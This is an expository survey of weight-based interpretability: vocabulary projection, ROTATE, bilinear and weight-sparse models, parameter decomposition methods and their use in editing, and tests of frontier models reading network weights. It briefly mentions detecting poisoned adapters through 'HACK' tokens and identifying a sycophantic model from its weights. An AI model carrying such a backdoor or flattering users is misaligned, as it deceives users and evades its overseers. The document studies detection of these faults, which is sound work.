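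### Turning weight vectors into words

Language has no known equivalent of the Fourier transform, and the closest substitute is the vocabulary. Researchers project a neuron's output vector into vocabulary space by taking its dot product with every token's vector in W_U. When the neuron's output is positive, it directly promotes the tokens with the highest scores and suppresses those with the lowest. This requires no text and takes a single matrix multiplication, but it ignores what later layers do with the neuron's output, so it tends to work better towards the end of a model.

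One can also use the singular value decomposition to split a whole matrix into outer products, then project their directions, called singular vectors. The probe for poisoned adapters used this method to look for "HACK" tokens. The method suits an attention head because nothing nonlinear happens between W_V and W_O. In an MLP, a nonlinear function comes between the input and output weights, so decomposing either matrix leaves out part of the computation.

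Another weakness is that singular vectors are always perpendicular, while features need not be. In the three-token example, W_O W_V doubles every vector, so both of its singular values are 2 and any two perpendicular directions are equally valid singular vectors. No choice of two directions can match all three tokens.

### Splitting a neuron with ROTATE

Projecting a neuron that has several functions gives a jumble of tokens. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) proposes a method called ROTATE to separate the functions. ROTATE relies on kurtosis, the same measure of extreme values that helped to detect poisoned adapters. The paper defines kurtosis as the average of ((score − mean)/standard deviation)⁴, minus 3, so that a normal distribution gets 0. The kurtosis is about 995 if 10 tokens out of 10,000 score 1 and the rest score 0, but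 −2 if half score 1 and half score 0.

Earlier research had identified neurons that each promote a single concept. In Llama-2-7B, the typical neuron of this kind had a higher vocabulary kurtosis than 90% of random neurons from the same layers, and in OLMo-7B it was 95%. ROTATE therefore searches near a neuron's weight vector w for a vector v with high kurtosis, by minimising

−λ log(1 + K(v)) + 1 − cos(w, v)

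where K(v) is the kurtosis of v's vocabulary scores. The first part rewards scores concentrated on few tokens, the second penalises moving away from w, and λ sets the balance. The search only considers reflections of w, which have the same length as w. When it finds a vector, which the team calls a vocabulary channel, it masks the tokens that stand out most and starts again, 50 times per weight vector.

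Researchers can identify a neuron's output channels without running the model. In one Gemma-2-2B-it neuron, these include one for "negative" and "positive", one for "wasn't" and "didn't", and one for "until" in several languages. The channels match the neuron's behavior on real text, where its output is positive on passages about polarity, such as code with minus signs, and negative on phrases such as "it wasn't until 1817".

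But a search for high kurtosis might find tokens that have little to do with the neuron. In a sample of 20 Gemma neurons, the channels' top tokens had a median rank of 122,302 out of 256,000 in the neuron's own projection, near the middle of the list. Avrahamy and colleagues take this as evidence that channels reveal tokens that a plain projection misses. It could also mean that the neuron is only weakly related to those tokens, so the case for the channels depends on tests of the running model.

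They tested 100 random neurons from each of two layers in Gemma-2-2B-it and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For the input side, they took the 1,000 texts that activated each neuron most and matched each text to the channel closest to its residual vector. Removing that channel from the neuron's weights brought the neuron's activation on the matching texts close to zero, while removing a different channel left it almost unchanged. The drop follows partly from arithmetic, because the team chose texts with a large component along the channel. The small effect of removing a different channel is more informative, because it shows that the channels can be removed separately.

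To study the output side, the researchers inserted the neuron's output vector into a prompt that makes the model repeat words, and counted how many of the words it produced belonged to a given channel. Removing that channel cut the count by 87% to 90%. Removing a different channel raised it by 14% to 24% on average, with wide variation between cases.

A stricter test was whether a channel's description predicts what activates the neuron. A language model wrote 40 sentences to fit each description and 40 neutral ones, and a channel passed if the neuron was significantly more active on the first set. In Llama, 71% of ROTATE's channels passed in layer 18 and 58% in layer 22. In Gemma, just under half passed. The best alternative, based on sparse autoencoders, did worse, with pass rates between 34% and 49%. Random descriptions passed between 17% and 25% of the time.

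The team then merged the channel descriptions into one description of the whole neuron. A language model compared it with two other descriptions, both based mainly on the texts that activate the neuron most. On 150 Llama neurons, ROTATE's descriptions won two to three times as often as the others. The advantage was largest on texts that activate a neuron moderately, while on the most activating texts ROTATE roughly tied with one of the other methods. One would expect this if the weights encode all of a neuron's functions and the top examples reflect only the most extreme one.

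ROTATE split the neuron into channels using weights alone, but the winning descriptions also relied on activations. The language model that wrote them was given each channel's top 50 tokens and the texts that activated it most, so the comparison didn't test weights against activations. ROTATE also can't find functions unrelated to particular words, such as keeping track of position.

### Layers without a switch

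Some researchers have instead tried to make the weights easier to read by changing the model. The nonlinear function is an obvious part to change. Whether a ReLU neuron is active depends on the whole input, so no simple formula in the weights describes how two input features combine.

Many current models, including Gemma and Llama, use gated MLPs, in which each neuron has two input vectors, w and v. The neuron takes the dot product of each with the residual vector x, passes one of the results through a nonlinear function, and multiplies the two together. In *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024) leave out the nonlinear function, so each neuron computes (w·x)(v·x). They report that models with these bilinear layers perform competitively.

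Any output of the layer is then a weighted sum of products of pairs of inputs, which one can write as xᵀAx, where A is a symmetric matrix calculated from the weights. Its eigenvectors split the output into separate squares. For a neuron that multiplies two inputs, for example,

x₁x₂ = (x₁ + x₂)²/4 − (x₁ − x₂)²/4

so the two eigenvectors lie along (1, 1) and (1, −1), with eigenvalues of ½ and −½. The equation holds for every input.

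In a classifier for handwritten digits, the main eigenvectors were recognisable as images of the digits, and the team could use the weights directly to construct inputs that fool the classifier. Their web page *Bilinear Decomposition* (2024) describes a circuit in a six-layer language model trained on children's stories. The circuit combines a feature for positive or negative sentiment with a feature for words such as "not", and reverses the sentiment when both are present. Multiplying the two features is well suited to this. If x₁ is 1 for "good" and −1 for "bad", and x₂ is 1 after "not" and 0 otherwise, then −x₁x₂ is −1 for "not good", 1 for "not bad", and 0 without "not".

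The weights were enough to interpret the digit model because its inputs are pixels and its outputs are labels. In the language model, the team first had to train sparse autoencoders on activations to find the features, and only the interactions between features came from the weights. The formula also gets more complicated with depth, because each bilinear layer doubles the highest power of the inputs. Two layers in a row give products of four inputs, and six give products of 64. *Weight-based Decomposition* (2024) found that adding noise during training, or penalising large weights, made the features easier to interpret.

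### Training with mostly zero weights

In November 2025, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI published a more radical redesign in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They trained transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest entries of each weight matrix to zero. They gradually reduced the fraction they kept during training, until only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero in the sparsest models. So few connections leave little room for the overlaps that superposition produces.

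To measure the effect, the team wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model has to choose between two next tokens. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that still performed well when every other part of the model was frozen at its average activation. The circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary, dense model equally good at predicting code. Deleting only a task's circuit severely damaged performance on that task.

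One task is to end a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit has 12 nodes (neurons and single channels that read, write or carry information) and 9 connections. In the first layer, one neuron detects an opening quotation mark of either kind, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A head in a later layer uses the first neuron's signal as its key, so it attends to the opening mark, and the second's as its value, so it carries the type of mark to the end of the string. The circuit's four main parts have 41 connections to the whole model, and the circuit uses 9 of them. Gao and colleagues think that someone could have found the circuit without any data for the task, but they ran the model to isolate it and again to check what each part does.

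A second circuit determines whether the model closes a list with "]" or, for a list inside another list, with "]]". One channel detects opening brackets, a head averages that channel over all the tokens so far, and a later head predicts "]]" if the average is high enough. This method is flawed because the average depends on the length of the text. Two brackets in 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but in 40 tokens they give 0.05, less than the 0.1 from a single bracket in 10 tokens. The team predicted from this that the model would fail on long nested lists, and it did, even with all of its parts in place, so the explanation passes the prediction test.

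OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) explains circuits that the researchers chose because they looked simple. Each circuit took a researcher about a day to explain, and the report acknowledges that large parts of the models remain unexplained.

In a model of a given size, setting more weights to zero makes the circuits simpler but the predictions worse. A larger model with the same number of nonzero weights does better on both counts, but it takes more compute to train. Gao and colleagues call their models extremely inefficient and don't expect them ever to match the best dense ones. They could not keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and GPT-3 has thousands of times as many. A year later, the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still describes scaling up readable models as difficult. The team also tried training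 a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with "bridges" that translate between their activations, but they call those results preliminary.

### Describing weights one at a time

A sparse model has few connections, so it may be possible to say what each one does. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, try to do this automatically. They set one MLP weight to zero, run the model on a body of text, and record where its predictions change. They then give the affected passages to a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, which writes 100 short Python functions as guesses at when the weight matters, for example when "the current token is 'import' or 'from'".

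To score a function, they put the weight back only where the function is true, and then only where it is false. A weight counts as interpretable if its best function restores at least 75% of the lost performance in the first case and at most 25% in the second. The function must be true for no more than half of the tokens, which rules out descriptions that cover almost everything. A function that picked half of the tokens at random would fail, because it would restore about 50% in both cases.

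They applied this to two sparse models and two dense ones. For the strictest measure, they scored each function again on ten new samples of text and required a reliably high average:

| Model | Same text | New text | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, trained on Python | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, trained on simple stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, trained on simple stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
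| Pythia-70m (dense) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The abstract reports 12% to 31% for the sparse models, but the strictest measure gives 15.0% and 9.6%. All these figures exclude zero weights, which need no explanation. Using a different language model to write the functions changed the rates by up to 30 percentage points, though the ranking of the four models stayed the same.

Part of the large gap between sparse and dense models may arise because a single weight matters less in a dense model. Removing one weight from a dense model usually changes the predictions so little that the effect is hard to tell from noise, and the sample from Pythia contained no weights with a large effect. A failed description therefore doesn't prove that a dense weight has no clear role. The method can also miss roles in sparse models, because its functions use only nearby tokens and can't express ideas such as "this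 phrase refers to a person".

Where reading the weights works, it gives more detail than a neuron's activations do. One neuron in the sparse story model seems to detect verbs of speech. It has 86 nonzero input weights, of which the 20 strongest had effects large enough to analyse. Some raise its activity on "said" and "whispered", while others lower it on "thought" and "believed", similar verbs that would otherwise be likely to activate it too. Someone who looked only at the texts that activate the neuron most would not see this suppression.

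Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim stress that their functions describe when a weight matters, not what it computes. Finding these functions also requires running the model many times for each weight, so the study examines weights but does not rely on them alone. They think the individual weight is probably the wrong unit to study in dense models, and they hope to apply the method to large language models once researchers find a better unit.

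## Can weight matrices be split into parts that each do one job?

Rank-one matrices are a natural candidate for the unit of analysis in a dense model, where a single weight may be too small and a whole matrix too large. Each responds to one input direction and adds one output direction. Every weight matrix is a sum of rank-one matrices, but there are infinitely many such sums for any matrix. Parameter decomposition, a family of methods that researchers now at Goodfire have developed since early 2025, searches for the sum whose terms correspond to separate jobs.

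The copying head from the three-token example shows what such a search could find. Its product W_O W_V, which doubles every vector, has no singular vectors that match the three tokens. But if w₁, w₂ and w₃ are the directions for "Ann", "Bob" and "met", it is also true that

W_O W_V = (4/3)(w₁w₁ᵀ + w₂w₂ᵀ + w₃w₃ᵀ)

where wwᵀ is the outer product of w with itself. Here each term copies one token. There are three terms in a two-dimensional space, which is more than the singular value decomposition can ever give, and their directions overlap. A method for real models has to prefer this sum to all the others without knowing the tokens in advance.

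### Three demands and a first attempt

In general, a decomposition has the form

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + Δ

where each term uvᵀ is a component and Δ is whatever the components leave out. A good decomposition should meet three demands:

- the components add up to the original matrix, so that Δ is small;
- the model needs only a few of them on any one input;
- each component is as simple as possible.

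The first requirement rules out components that describe a different network with the same answers, and the last prevents the whole model from counting as one component.

Attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), the earliest of these methods, had a loss (a quantity to be minimised in training) for each requirement. One loss was the squared difference between the original weights and the sum of the components. For another, APD used gradients to estimate how much each component influenced the output for a given input, kept only the few with the highest estimates, and penalised any change in the output. The third penalised components of high rank.

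APD recovered known mechanisms in toy networks but was impractical for anything larger. Each component was a complete set of weights for the network, so a thousand components for a model with 67 million weights would require 67 billion numbers. Gradients are also an unreliable guide to a component's importance. When an attention head already puts nearly all its attention on one position, a small change in the attention scores has almost no effect, so the gradient is close to zero even if removing the component would ruin the output.

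### Learning which components matter

Stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD), also from 2025, addressed both problems. Its components are rank-one and each belong to a single matrix, so a component of a 768 by 768 matrix takes 1,536 numbers instead of 589,824. Instead of using gradients, SPD trains a second network that takes the model's activations and assigns every component a causal importance, g, at every token position. If g is 0, removing the component at that position does not affect the output, and if g is 1, removing it does.

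Training checks these values by running the model with the components at reduced strength. Each component's strength is

m = g + (1 − g)r

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. A component with an importance of 1 always stays at full strength, one with 0.2 can fall anywhere between 0.2 and 1, and one with 0 can vanish. The leftover Δ counts as unimportant, so its strength also varies freely. SPD then penalises the difference between the model's normal output and its output under these strengths, measured by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. A second loss pushes the importance values down, and a third keeps Δ small. The importance network therefore has to call as many components unimportant as it can without the output changing.

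SPD required little enough compute for researchers to try it on a single layer of GPT-2 small. But Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) write in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* that nobody had checked whether the output stayed the same under the worst choice of strengths as well as under random ones. The difference matters when components cancel. Suppose one component adds 5 to a logit and another subtracts 5. Removing both leaves the logit unchanged, but removing either one alone changes it by 5, so both are important. Random strengths understate their importance, and the gap grows with the number of cancelling pairs. With 100 such pairs acting on the same logit, random strengths typically shift it by about 20, while the worst choice shifts it by 500.

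### Choosing the worst removals

Bushnaq and colleagues therefore added an adversarial search to SPD and called the result adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD). VPD uses gradient ascent to find the component strengths that damage the output most, within the limits set by the importance values. It then trains the components and the importance network to reduce the damage from both these strengths and random ones.

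They justify the strictness with an example of a worthless decomposition. It has one component for each text in the training data, which produces the model's exact output on that text and is labeled important only there. One more component makes them all sum to the original weights. If the test runs only the important component for each text, this lookup table reproduces the model perfectly, yet it contains no information about how the model works. It fails once the test can also switch on some of the other components, because they weren't designed to leave the output on each other's texts unchanged.

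A decomposition that passes the stricter test also lets researchers combine explanations. If one set of components accounts for the model's output on one text and another set accounts for its output on a second, the two sets together should still give the right output on both. Bushnaq and colleagues hope to use this to build up from explaining single prompts to explaining whole abilities.

VPD's other new loss concerns simplicity. Low rank doesn't guarantee that a component does only one job, because two jobs that write in the same direction u can merge without raising the rank:

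uv₁ᵀ + uv₂ᵀ = u(v₁ + v₂)ᵀ

Bushnaq and colleagues had seen components with two unrelated jobs, one for positive values of v·x and one for negative values. To discourage this, VPD gives components that are important more often a larger penalty per use. In a simplified case with importances of 0 or 1, a component that matters on n tokens in a batch adds a penalty of n log₂(1 + n). One component that matters on 100 tokens adds 666, but two that matter on 50 each add 567 together, so splitting reduces the penalty. Bushnaq and colleagues are not confident that this remedy is the best one.

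### A four-layer model in 10,000 parts

The team applied VPD to a four-layer language model they had trained themselves. The model has 67 million weights, about 28 million of them outside the embedding. They allowed 38,912 components for its 24 attention and MLP matrices, but only 9,972 ended up in use. On average, 205 of those in use, or about 2%, were important at any one token.

The table shows how well the components predict text without the leftover Δ. The loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability given to the correct next token. The last column shows the point in the original model's training when it reached the same loss.

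| Components in use | Loss | Share of original training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All components at full strength | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Unimportant ones at random strengths | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

The rise from 2.71 to 2.94 is larger than it looks, because the original model reached 2.94 after only an eighth of its training. The 205 components per token therefore account for most of the model's performance but leave out much of what it learned later. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that a sparse autoencoder with 16 million features, inserted into a single layer of GPT-4, scored 10% on the same measure, although the two models may not have trained equally efficiently.

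The results are weaker when the strengths are chosen adversarially. After 20 steps of searching for the worst case, the output's KL divergence from the original model's is 0.83. If the original gave a token probability 1, a divergence of that size would mean the probability had dropped to about 0.44. The divergence is 3.8 at 80 steps and 25 at 160, by which point the output no longer resembles the original's. Evidently the model cannot do without some combinations of supposedly unimportant components.

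Bushnaq and colleagues don't think complete robustness is the right goal either. When the three-token head attends to "Ann", for example, it changes the three logits by 2, −1 and −1. Without the component that copies "Bob", it changes them by 5/3, −1/3 and −4/3. The "Bob" component has no role in copying "Ann", but it overlaps with the "Ann" direction, and an adversarial search through thousands of components can add up many small overlaps of this kind. The team suggests requiring only enough robustness for the removals that people would want to perform, but they say they don't know how much that is.

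### Comparison with transcoders

The main alternatives to VPD are transcoders, which are wider, sparsely active networks trained to imitate a model's MLP layers. A transcoder can imitate a layer well and still work differently from it. One sign of this is feature splitting, where a larger transcoder replaces a general feature with several narrow ones. When the team raised the number of components available to VPD from half to four times the usual amount, the number it used stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, whereas the number of features the transcoders used grew almost in proportion to their size.

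VPD predicted text better than transcoders for a given number of active parts, under three ways of counting them, when each method was trained in its standard way. But this comparison favoured VPD, because VPD trains on the model's final output and transcoders normally train on each layer's output. When the team gave all the methods the same objectives, VPD's lead disappeared, although it performed better than the transcoders when tested on an objective not used in training.

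The VPD team used an intruder test to compare how interpretable the components are. A language model sees four texts on which a component is active and one on which it is not, and has to pick out the odd one, so guessing would be right 20% of the time. VPD's components scored about as well as ordinary transcoder features, provided that the team ignored importance values below 0.1. The case for VPD is therefore that its components are parts of the actual weights and work for both attention and MLPs, rather than that they have clearer meanings.

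### Attention spread across heads

Researchers usually treat attention heads as the units of an attention layer, but a component can span all the heads in its layer. The score that a head gives to an earlier position is a sum over pairs of a query component and a key component. Each pair contributes

(v_Q·x)(u_Q·u_K)(v_K·x′)

where x is the residual vector at the current token and x′ the one at the earlier token. (This leaves out normalisation and a rotation that makes u_Q·u_K depend on the distance between the two.) The middle factor comes from the weights alone, so one can look up which pairs can interact before running any text.

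In the second layer, one such pair is important on nearly every token and interacts most strongly at short distances. It makes the model attend to the previous token, which is the first step of an induction head. One head does most of this, but others do it too, so studying that head alone would reveal only part of the mechanism. Removing the pair's query component reduced attention to recent tokens in all of these heads, while removing any other query component had no visible effect on it.

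A more specialised query component responds to most linking verbs, such as "is", "was" and "seems", but it is usually important only after "it", "there" or "here", as in "there is a problem". This is because one of the key components it interacts with responds to "it" and the other mostly to "there", so in "she was" the query has nothing to match. A verb late in a passage also often attends to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence, an error that readers would not guess from a label such as "detects 'it is'".

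### Six components or 150

Bushnaq and colleagues also traced how components work together on single prompts. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. They searched for the smallest set of components that preserves this prediction and drew an attribution graph, a diagram of how strongly each one influences the others.

When the search tested the selected components with everything else removed, it needed only six. They form two paths that are easy to follow. Four detect that "princess" is female and carry this information to the position of "lost". The other two detect the verb and make a pronoun likely. Together, the six give "her" a probability of 0.895, well above the full model's.

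That improvement is a warning sign, since a faithful account of a model should not outperform it. When the team used an adversarial search to set the strengths of the remaining components, the probability of "her" fell below 0.0005. The six components are enough to produce the answer, but they don't suppress other parts of the model that push towards different answers. When the team included adversarial strengths in the search for components, the set grew to 150. That graph is still incomplete, because the same kind of test lowers the probability of "her" to 0.443. The team did not try to explain the whole graph.

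The main path does hold up in the full model, where removing the last of the four gender components changes the top prediction to "his". For "The prince lost", the team found a graph of 160 components, 95 of which are also in the first graph. The corresponding short path for "prince" has six components and is less specific to gender. When the team ran the princess prompt through only those six, the model predicted "his". This suggests that "his" is the default and that the model predicts "her" only when there is evidence for it.

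Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that the same flaw probably affects a large share of published circuits, because researchers usually find circuits by removing everything else at once. The criticism seems to apply to the circuit search in OpenAI's weight-sparse models, which froze all the other parts at their averages. Those circuits have other support, though, because researchers used one of them to correctly predict that the model would fail on long nested lists. A worst-case search can exploit harmless overlaps, so 150 may be too high, although six is too low.

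### Editing a component

Once we know what a component reads and writes, one way to edit the model is to replace u and keep v, so that the component still responds to the same inputs. Bushnaq and colleagues tried this with a component that is active on the first character of emoticons, such as the colon in ":)", but not on ordinary colons. Because the component's v·x is negative on those characters, they gave it an output vector pointing directly away from the token "o". The two minus signs cancel, so the component now adds a vector towards "o", which should make the model complete every emoticon as a surprised face. The edit worked, but it also had some effect on other text.

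They compared the manual edit with LoRA adapters for the same matrix, which they trained to predict "o" after an emoticon's first character and to leave nearby tokens alone. An adapter trained on 10 examples disturbed the surrounding tokens less than the manual edit but disturbed unrelated text more. With 947 examples, the adapter was better on both counts. By the standard for the correction test, the edit falls short of ordinary methods, and the team chose the task because the model happened to have components devoted to it. They see more promise for such edits where labelled examples are hard to get. In this experiment, the team used the component to find training examples for the adapters, by picking passages in which it was important.

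### Decomposing only what one needs

A full decomposition takes a lot of compute, and most of it is irrelevant to someone interested in a single behaviour. But running VPD on only the relevant texts leaves the components partly arbitrary. If x is the only input, one can add any vector orthogonal to x to v without changing v·x. The component then works as before on x but behaves unpredictably on other inputs.

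*Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (Vigouroux and Sharkey, 2026) solves this by training on two streams of text. On the target texts, a few components have to reproduce the output while an adversarial search varies Δ and the unimportant components. On general text, Δ stays at full strength, so it can handle everything that the target texts never use. Components that are important on general text still count against the total, which discourages them from interfering there.

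On the four-layer model from the VPD work, they targeted CSS, the language that styles web pages. This took about 7% of the compute of the full decomposition and produced 1,638 components. A model made of only those components stays fairly close to the original on CSS, with a KL divergence of about 0.6, but breaks down on other text, often repeating "the" on English and "count" on Python. Removing all 1,638 from the original model would not remove CSS cleanly, because many of them are also used for other text. But some are very specific, including one that responds to indentation in CSS but not in Python. Removing these specific components one at a time damaged the model's performance on CSS and left other languages almost unchanged.

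They then moved to a 12-layer model with 85 million weights outside the embedding. The model had memorised the endings of two lines that Python programmers usually use to load popular libraries, "import numpy as np" and "import pandas as pd". The decomposition found 248 components for the two lines. Removing the components specific to one line stopped the model from completing that line, with a divergence below 0.01 on other text. When the pair repeated the experiment without the general text, each removal caused heavy side effects.

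Next, they rewired the model by swapping output vectors between the two lines. Apart from a rescaling, this replaces

u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ with u₂v₁ᵀ + u₁v₂ᵀ

so that the input that used to trigger "np" now triggers "pd", and the reverse. They swapped one pair of components in an attention value matrix and one in an MLP output matrix. The edited model completed "import numpy as" with "pd" and "import pandas as" with "np", including inside longer programs, and its predictions on most other tokens barely changed. Even where the original predicted "np" in unrelated contexts, the edited model still did.

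Swapping components gives better evidence than removing them, because training never optimised them for swapping. The researchers had to know what each vector did to predict the result, and these were the only two pairs they tried. Vigouroux and Sharkey say this is still an easy case, because each memorised line is three tokens long and has a single fixed ending. Facts that can be worded in many ways would be harder to isolate.

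Backup mechanisms are a more serious problem for anyone who wants to delete something. Because the method is pushed to use few components, it tends to keep one mechanism and leave its backup in Δ. Vigouroux and Sharkey confirmed this with a toy network trained to do the same job twice. They looked for the same effect in their language models by checking whether removing a component damaged the extracted circuit more than the full model. They found no clear sign of missing parts for the two Python lines, but they found some for CSS. Full decompositions have the same weakness.

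### Tying components to features

Even the 12-layer model is tiny by current standards. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, propose a method for larger ones, activation-supported parameter decomposition (ASPD). Each component gets a partner, a feature from a sparse autoencoder that they train on the residual stream at the same time. The component is on when its feature is active and off otherwise. If W turns x into y, the components have to reproduce y as

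Σ g(v·x)u

where g is 1 or 0 and about 32 components are on at a time. The learning signal comes directly from the matrix's own output. In VPD it comes from the end of the model, after every later layer has acted on it.

The team tested ASPD on one matrix in each of three models. In Qwen3-8B, they decomposed an attention output matrix, one of roughly 250 weight matrices in the model. They also ran VPD and a transcoder, treating the transcoder's input and output vectors as components. The table shows the scores on the intruder test, where guessing gives 0.20.

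| Method | GPT-2 small | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASPD | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| Transcoder | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.60 |
| VPD | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.22 |

VPD's components were little better than noise on the two larger models. Ignoring importance values below 0.1 raised its score on GPT-2 to 0.53, but its scores on the other two stayed at 0.22 and 0.26. Cao and colleagues ran these tests of a rival method themselves, and VPD may have scored poorly because weakening unimportant components in one matrix of a deep model changes the final output too little for it to learn from. That would still be a practical limitation of VPD, and giving it the same local signal helped only slightly.

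To edit a model, the team removed the components estimated to affect a chosen feature most. In Qwen3-8B, ASPD's edits were 6.7 times as concentrated on that feature as the removal of random components, while VPD's did no better than random. The chosen feature still accounted for only about 5% of the total change in feature activity, with the rest spread across thousands of other features.

ASPD gets these results by dropping two of VPD's requirements. Its components don't have to add up to W, and it doesn't test whether unused components can be removed safely in arbitrary combinations. It is therefore closer to a transcoder than to VPD, and Cao and colleagues show that a transcoder is a special case of their formulation. They left out the extra losses because these mostly made the transcoder version worse, but they agree that testing combinations could make components more modular and guard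 against feature splitting.

They also decomposed all 72 attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 small into 442,368 components. They then looked for a circuit that other researchers had already mapped, which completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". One attention head in this circuit helps the model avoid the repeated name. ASPD found a query and a key component in that head, and subtracting them from the weights largely removed the relevant attention pattern. Recovering a known circuit is a useful check, although components are easier to recognise when one knows what to look for.

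### Separate parts, partial explanations

If a matrix had one true set of parts, two runs of the same method should find it. When Bushnaq and colleagues repeated their full decomposition from a different random start, the best-matching components had an average cosine similarity of 0.48 for output vectors and 0.51 for input vectors, where 1 means identical directions. Targeted decompositions agreed more closely, particularly on the input vectors.

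Vigouroux and Sharkey argue that some of this variation is harmless. If a mechanism needs a rank-two matrix, it can be split into rank-one pieces in many equally good ways, and only their sum is meaningful. VPD can group components afterwards, though its authors barely tuned that step and seldom used it. Other variation is an error. Rotating a query matrix and a key matrix together can leave their scores unchanged, so a run may find directions that differ from the model's own. Adversarial removal should prevent this, because it mixes the new matrices with the originals, but Vigouroux and Sharkey still see signs of drift.

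The choice of target also affects the result. Processing the two Python lines involves 77 components in a targeted decomposition of the four-layer model and 1,708 in the full one, because components that always act together on the target texts can merge. The number of parts therefore does not directly measure how many mechanisms the model has.

A list of separate parts also does not yet explain how they compute anything. Bushnaq and colleagues say that their graphs show how strongly one component influenced another on a prompt, but not the function that relates them. Nobody could calculate the model's output from the graph alone. That would require knowing how components combine inside the nonlinear functions of the MLPs, which the team has only begun to study. They also lack a general measure of a component's simplicity, so they rely on low rank and infrequent use instead.

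Much remains to be interpreted even in their small model. It uses 158 components to close a single angle bracket in "< u , v >", and most of them seem to specialise in closing brackets and similar marks. The team described many of these components individually but could not work out what at least one responds to. They intend to automate this work because tracing circuits by hand is already too slow for a model with four layers.

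## Can another AI model read the weights?

Tracing circuits by hand is already too slow for a model with four layers, so several groups have tried giving the weights to another AI model. Atkinson (2024) explains in *Exploring Automated Weight Space Interpretability* that, since the weights and architecture fully specify a network's behaviour, one could train a second network to take in the weights and output an interpretation. He notes that much of the earlier work had more modest aims, such as recovering a network's training settings. By late 2026, researchers were also testing whether general-purpose language models could interpret weights without extra training.

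### What GPT-6 Astra could tell from weights

On 2 November 2026, Rikiya Takehi and colleagues at MIT published *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, a blog post about OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. They gave Astra the weights of small networks and asked in plain language what each network had learned to do. The table is based on Kundu's summary of their reading tests.

| Networks | What Astra had | Result |
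|---|---|---|
| Four networks that play simple games | Printed weights, no tools | Named all four games |
| Three image generators, each for one shape | Printed weights | Named all three shapes |
| Three small language models, for Python, English and romanised Japanese | Weights of the four middle layers | Right language in 6 of 6 attempts, and exactly the right copying heads |
| Pairs of Gemma 3 270M models, one of them sycophantic | Weights only | Right in 0 of 4 attempts |
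| The same pairs | Weights and attention patterns | Right for all three pairs |

(A sycophantic model agrees with whatever the user suggests.) The post also covers writing new networks and repairing a small language model, Qwen3.5-0.8B.

The post's subtitle claims that language models can "natively" read weights, and critics soon objected to the word. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey et al., 2026) collects several of their responses. Matthew Honnibal pointed out that only three of the eight experiments rely on raw weights alone, and that Astra could use Python in every experiment on language models. Astra found the copying heads by multiplying weight matrices, as Elhage and colleagues had done in 2021, although nobody had told it to. Neel Nanda called the work cool, but saw it as evidence that Astra is good at "old school mechanistic interpretability research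 rather than anything spooky". Fazl Barez of Oxford University, quoted in the Hindustan Times, thinks the ability probably emerged only because Astra's training included earlier experiments in which people did the same thing.

The MIT team attempted most tests one to four times. Repeated attempts and controls matter because a model can sometimes guess a network's purpose from its shape or from the kinds of networks people usually train.

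### Shuffled weights

Goworek and colleagues at the Alan Turing Institute began a three-day replication the day after the post appeared. They showed the four game networks to Astra and to Claude Opus 5.5 three times each, and both models named the right game every time. On the image generators, one model was right in all 9 cases and the other in 8.

The team then shuffled the weights within each matrix, a control the MIT team had also used. Shuffling keeps the network's shape and the overall mix of large and small weights but scrambles which input connects to which neuron. Both models fell to chance, so their earlier answers depended on the weights.

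The same control showed that some models are worse at reading weights. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model, was right about 11 of 28 real networks (39%) and 4 of 14 shuffled ones (29%), which is little evidence that it can read weights. It answered "Pac-Man" for seven of the eight shuffled game networks, with a median confidence of 80%. Qwen3.8-27B, which is much smaller than the frontier models, named the right game in 50 of 132 runs on real weights (38%) and 17 of 116 on shuffled ones (15%), so it seems to get some information from the weights.

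The ability is also recent. Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025, answered "Freeway" for 19 of 20 game networks. Claude Opus 5, from July 2026, got 28 of 29 networks right.

### A map in the first layer

The game networks see a board of 10 by 10 squares, with separate input channels for the player's piece, moving objects, rewards and obstacles. Every first-layer weight therefore belongs to a known square and a known kind of object. In its simplest form, a training step changes the weight that connects an input x to a neuron by

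Δw = −ηδx

where η is the step size and δ measures how the error depends on the neuron's input. If a kind of object never appears on a square, x is always zero there, and the weight keeps its small random starting value. The sizes of the first-layer weights are therefore close to a record of where things appeared during training.

Sean Goedecke showed that a few lines of code can turn these sizes into a heatmap that people can read for themselves. The heatmap of the Breakout network shows the paddle as a row along the bottom of the board, and that of the Pac-Man network shows the corridors of the maze. These patterns disappear when the weights are shuffled.

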